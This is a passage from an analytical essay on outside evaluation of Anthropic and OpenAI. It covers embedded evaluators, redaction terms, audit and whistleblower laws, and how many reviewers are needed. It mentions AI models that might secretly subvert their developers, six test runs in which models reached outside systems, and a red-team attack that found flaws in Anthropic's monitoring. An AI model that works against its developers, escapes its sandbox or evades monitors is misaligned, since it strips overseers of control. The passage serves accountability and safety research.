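The public did learn something from METR's access, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

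METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have seen a firmer answer than the one the company had reached in private.

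### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Both companies have since started doing so.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It wrote in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. (The November study was a separate project that began earlier, so its heavy redactions are not a test of the new terms.)

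Most other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers for them, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

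The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI show how much room there is between two arrangements that both count as embedded:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | At first, selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some of the researchers |
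| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to a redaction | METR can dispute it publicly | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements and its choice of organisations, but he concluded that access for selected organisations falls short of what Altman had promised. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

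Apollo's assignment has one feature that Coral would like, because it consists of four claims that could be false:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

A single log entry could disprove the third claim. The fourth is only partly testable until somebody specifies which monitor is responsible for detection and how often it may miss. Writing claims down like this also reduces the problem of recognising talent, because checking a particular claim often takes less skill than designing a system that makes it true. Reviewers still need skill to notice when a necessary claim has been left out.

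### What the law requires

Both companies let evaluators in voluntarily. In late September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they committed to independent external auditors, but it is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed a law on auditors in 2026. A developer subject to an audit requirement can no longer simply refuse a review, but how much outsiders learn depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and how much of the result becomes public.

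An annual audit is also slow relative to the pace of AI development. Anthropic finished three models in about four months, so at that rate an auditor who came once a year would find nine new ones. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the Illinois audits begin that same year.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company with billions in funding but no sales, such as SSI, would presumably be exempt.

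### Employees who report dangers

Employees know more than any visitor and are there when something goes wrong, but they also have a lot to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after *Vox* reported it.

SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that it comes from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff whose job includes handling serious safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, the federal authorities or a manager who can investigate, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer with other duties who finds a problem may have to rely on more general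 laws, and so may an evaluator from METR, who isn't an employee of the developer.

Such a channel suits closed research fairly well, because an employee can show the evidence to an official without showing it to rivals. The alternative is often to resign and warn the public in general terms, as Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did in September 2026. According to Singh, he told *WIRED* the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". A warning like that may be correct, but outsiders can do little to check it.

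OpenAI's terms for Apollo make conversations with staff less useful, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers wouldn't know what it was. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would at least make it easier for an employee to tell a reviewer where to look.

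### Can reviewers do the job?

The developers still control access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations, and both companies choose their own reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but Chan and Huamani note that its work depends on the model access and free usage that AI companies give it.

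Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business is one of Anthropic's evaluators, is in a weaker position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly funds Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. That seems right, especially for a reviewer who might have to recommend stopping a profitable project. METR's criticism in May shows that a reviewer can resist such pressure, but a law that guaranteed access would be safer than relying on reviewers to do so.

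Staffing is a problem too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He preferred having the six to having none, but expected them to miss whatever they had no time to read.

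Anthropic's incidents support him. Six of its 141,006 test runs reached outside systems. A reviewer reading 300 runs at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the six, and would need to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Reviewers can instead search for suspicious cases or have AI do the reading, though the AI that METR used in August was sometimes biased.

Yudkowsky would add that the people who choose the six may not recognise the right ones. This is less of a problem when choosing reviewers than when choosing builders, because a reviewer can prove their skill by breaking something. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An executive can see that the monitor has failed without being a good judge of security. If the attacker finds nothing, however,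 the executive still has to guess how good the attacker was.

Every extra reader might also leak. Suppose 500 employees know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of a leak is then 39.4%, and adding six equally careful reviewers raises it to 39.7%. In a closed group of five people who each have a 5% chance of leaking, adding six reviewers with the same 5% chance would raise it from 23% to 43%. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak objection to outside review for a company like Anthropic, but a fairly strong one for a small project of the kind MIRI ran. A small project could invite one reviewer instead of six, or show reviewers its test results and safeguards without the central idea. Anthropic does something similar when it withholds its model architecture from METR, though METR then can't check any safety claim that depends on the architecture.

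Even a thorough confidential review does little for researchers elsewhere. They can't build on evidence they haven't seen or find the reviewer's mistakes, and another developer whose monitors have a flaw the review found may never hear about it. Secrecy also hurts developers themselves. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It therefore published a measure of its models' progress over time, although the figures were competitively sensitive.

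Reviewers could share more of their findings without revealing designs. For example, they could publish a successful attack on a monitor once the developer has fixed the monitor, and other companies could try the attack on their own monitors the same day.
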